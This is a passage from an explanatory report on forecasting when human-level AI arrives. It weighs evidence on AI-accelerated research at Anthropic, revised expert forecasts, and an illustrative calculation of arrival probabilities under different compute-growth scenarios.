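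The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that AI labour matters. Anthropic was also adding computing power quickly while its progress accelerated, so the evidence doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Nobody has yet observed what happens to AI-assisted research when the supply of compute stops growing.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply in response to METR's assessment. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They then estimated in several ways when AI could take over a company's AI research:

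| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
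| Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same company's figures and most extend a trend only a year or two old. The earliest date comes from the few runs of the group's model that fit the new evidence. Since the model had given that outcome a very low probability, those runs may not be a good guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and their search for what went wrong in the model was preliminary.

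Other insiders expect something similar a little later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark can see unpublished results, but his company benefits when people believe progress is fast.

Broader surveys give much later dates. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 2047, but they answered a year before the first reasoning models, so their forecasts take little of the recent progress into account. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in 2026 and still gave 2050 for AI that can do most non-physical work.

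The gap between 2050 and a roughly even chance before 2028 comes from a disagreement about AI itself, not from different definitions. The AI Futures Project's test, beating top experts at virtually everything, is if anything harder to pass than the panel's, except that the panel also limits cost. Forecasters get dates like 2027 if they assume that automated research will quickly remove AI's remaining weaknesses in judgement and messy work, and dates like 2050 if they assume that this will take decades.

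### Before or after compute slows

If each 1% increase in training compute is a trial with about the same chance of producing human-level AI, then AI is more likely to arrive in a given year before compute growth slows than in a year just after. A year of fivefold growth contains 162 trials, while a year of 1.49-fold growth contains 40. The yearly chance of arrival would therefore fall by about three-quarters when spending levelled off, and forecasters should expect a long wait if human-level AI hadn't arrived by then.

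One reply is that algorithms would keep improving. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies annual growth of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms to get about 11-fold growth in effective compute. Without growth in investment, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is 62% of the earlier rate, so the yearly chance would fall by only about two-fifths. This assumes that algorithms would improve at the same pace with less new compute, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model they would improve more slowly.

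AI-driven research could weaken the argument further. If AI labour can replace scarce experiments, progress might accelerate after spending levels off. Genewein and colleagues think using AI to improve AI could in principle make growth faster than exponential, but they expect frictions to slow this growth eventually, though nobody knows at what point.

The argument also assumes that every step in compute is equally likely to produce human-level AI. Someone who accepts Cotra's larger anchors would disagree, because they think the requirement is still many orders of magnitude away, so the next few years of fast growth would cover very little of the likely range. Even if AI is more likely to arrive in any given early year than in any given later one, there are far more later years. Three years of fivefold annual growth would increase compute about as much as the next 12 years at 1.49-fold. The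 argument is a good reason to expect the yearly chance of human-level AI to fall after a slowdown, but it doesn't show that AI will probably arrive before one.

### An illustrative calculation

A forecaster can combine the two claims by giving each its own number. Every input here is illustrative. Suppose there is a 40% chance that training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, and a 60% chance that it does so only until the end of 2027. In both cases it then grows 1.49-fold a year. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute, with the better algorithms that come with it, has a 15% chance of producing human-level AI if earlier increases haven't. After *k* orders of magnitude, the chance of arrival is

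1 − 0.85^*k*

Counting from the end of 2026, this gives:

| | Orders of magnitude by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Orders of magnitude by 2040 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth until 2030 | 2.8 | 37% | 4.5 | 52% |
| Fast growth until 2027 | 1.2 | 18% | 3.0 | 38% |
| Combined | | 25% | | 44% |

The combined figure for 2030 is 0.4 × 37% + 0.6 × 18%, and the one for 2040 works the same way.

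Doubling the chance of continued growth to 80% raises the combined chances only to 33% by 2030 and 49% by 2040. Changing the chance assigned to each tenfold increase has a much larger effect. At 30% per tenfold increase, the combined chances are 46% by 2030 and 71% by 2040. Davidson's compute trials, counted from 1956, give only about 2% per tenfold increase, which lowers the combined chances to 4% by 2030 and 7% by 2040.

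The calculation makes algorithmic progress depend on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues do. A forecaster who thinks AI can speed up research without more chips should raise all four conditional probabilities, especially the two for cases where compute growth slows early.
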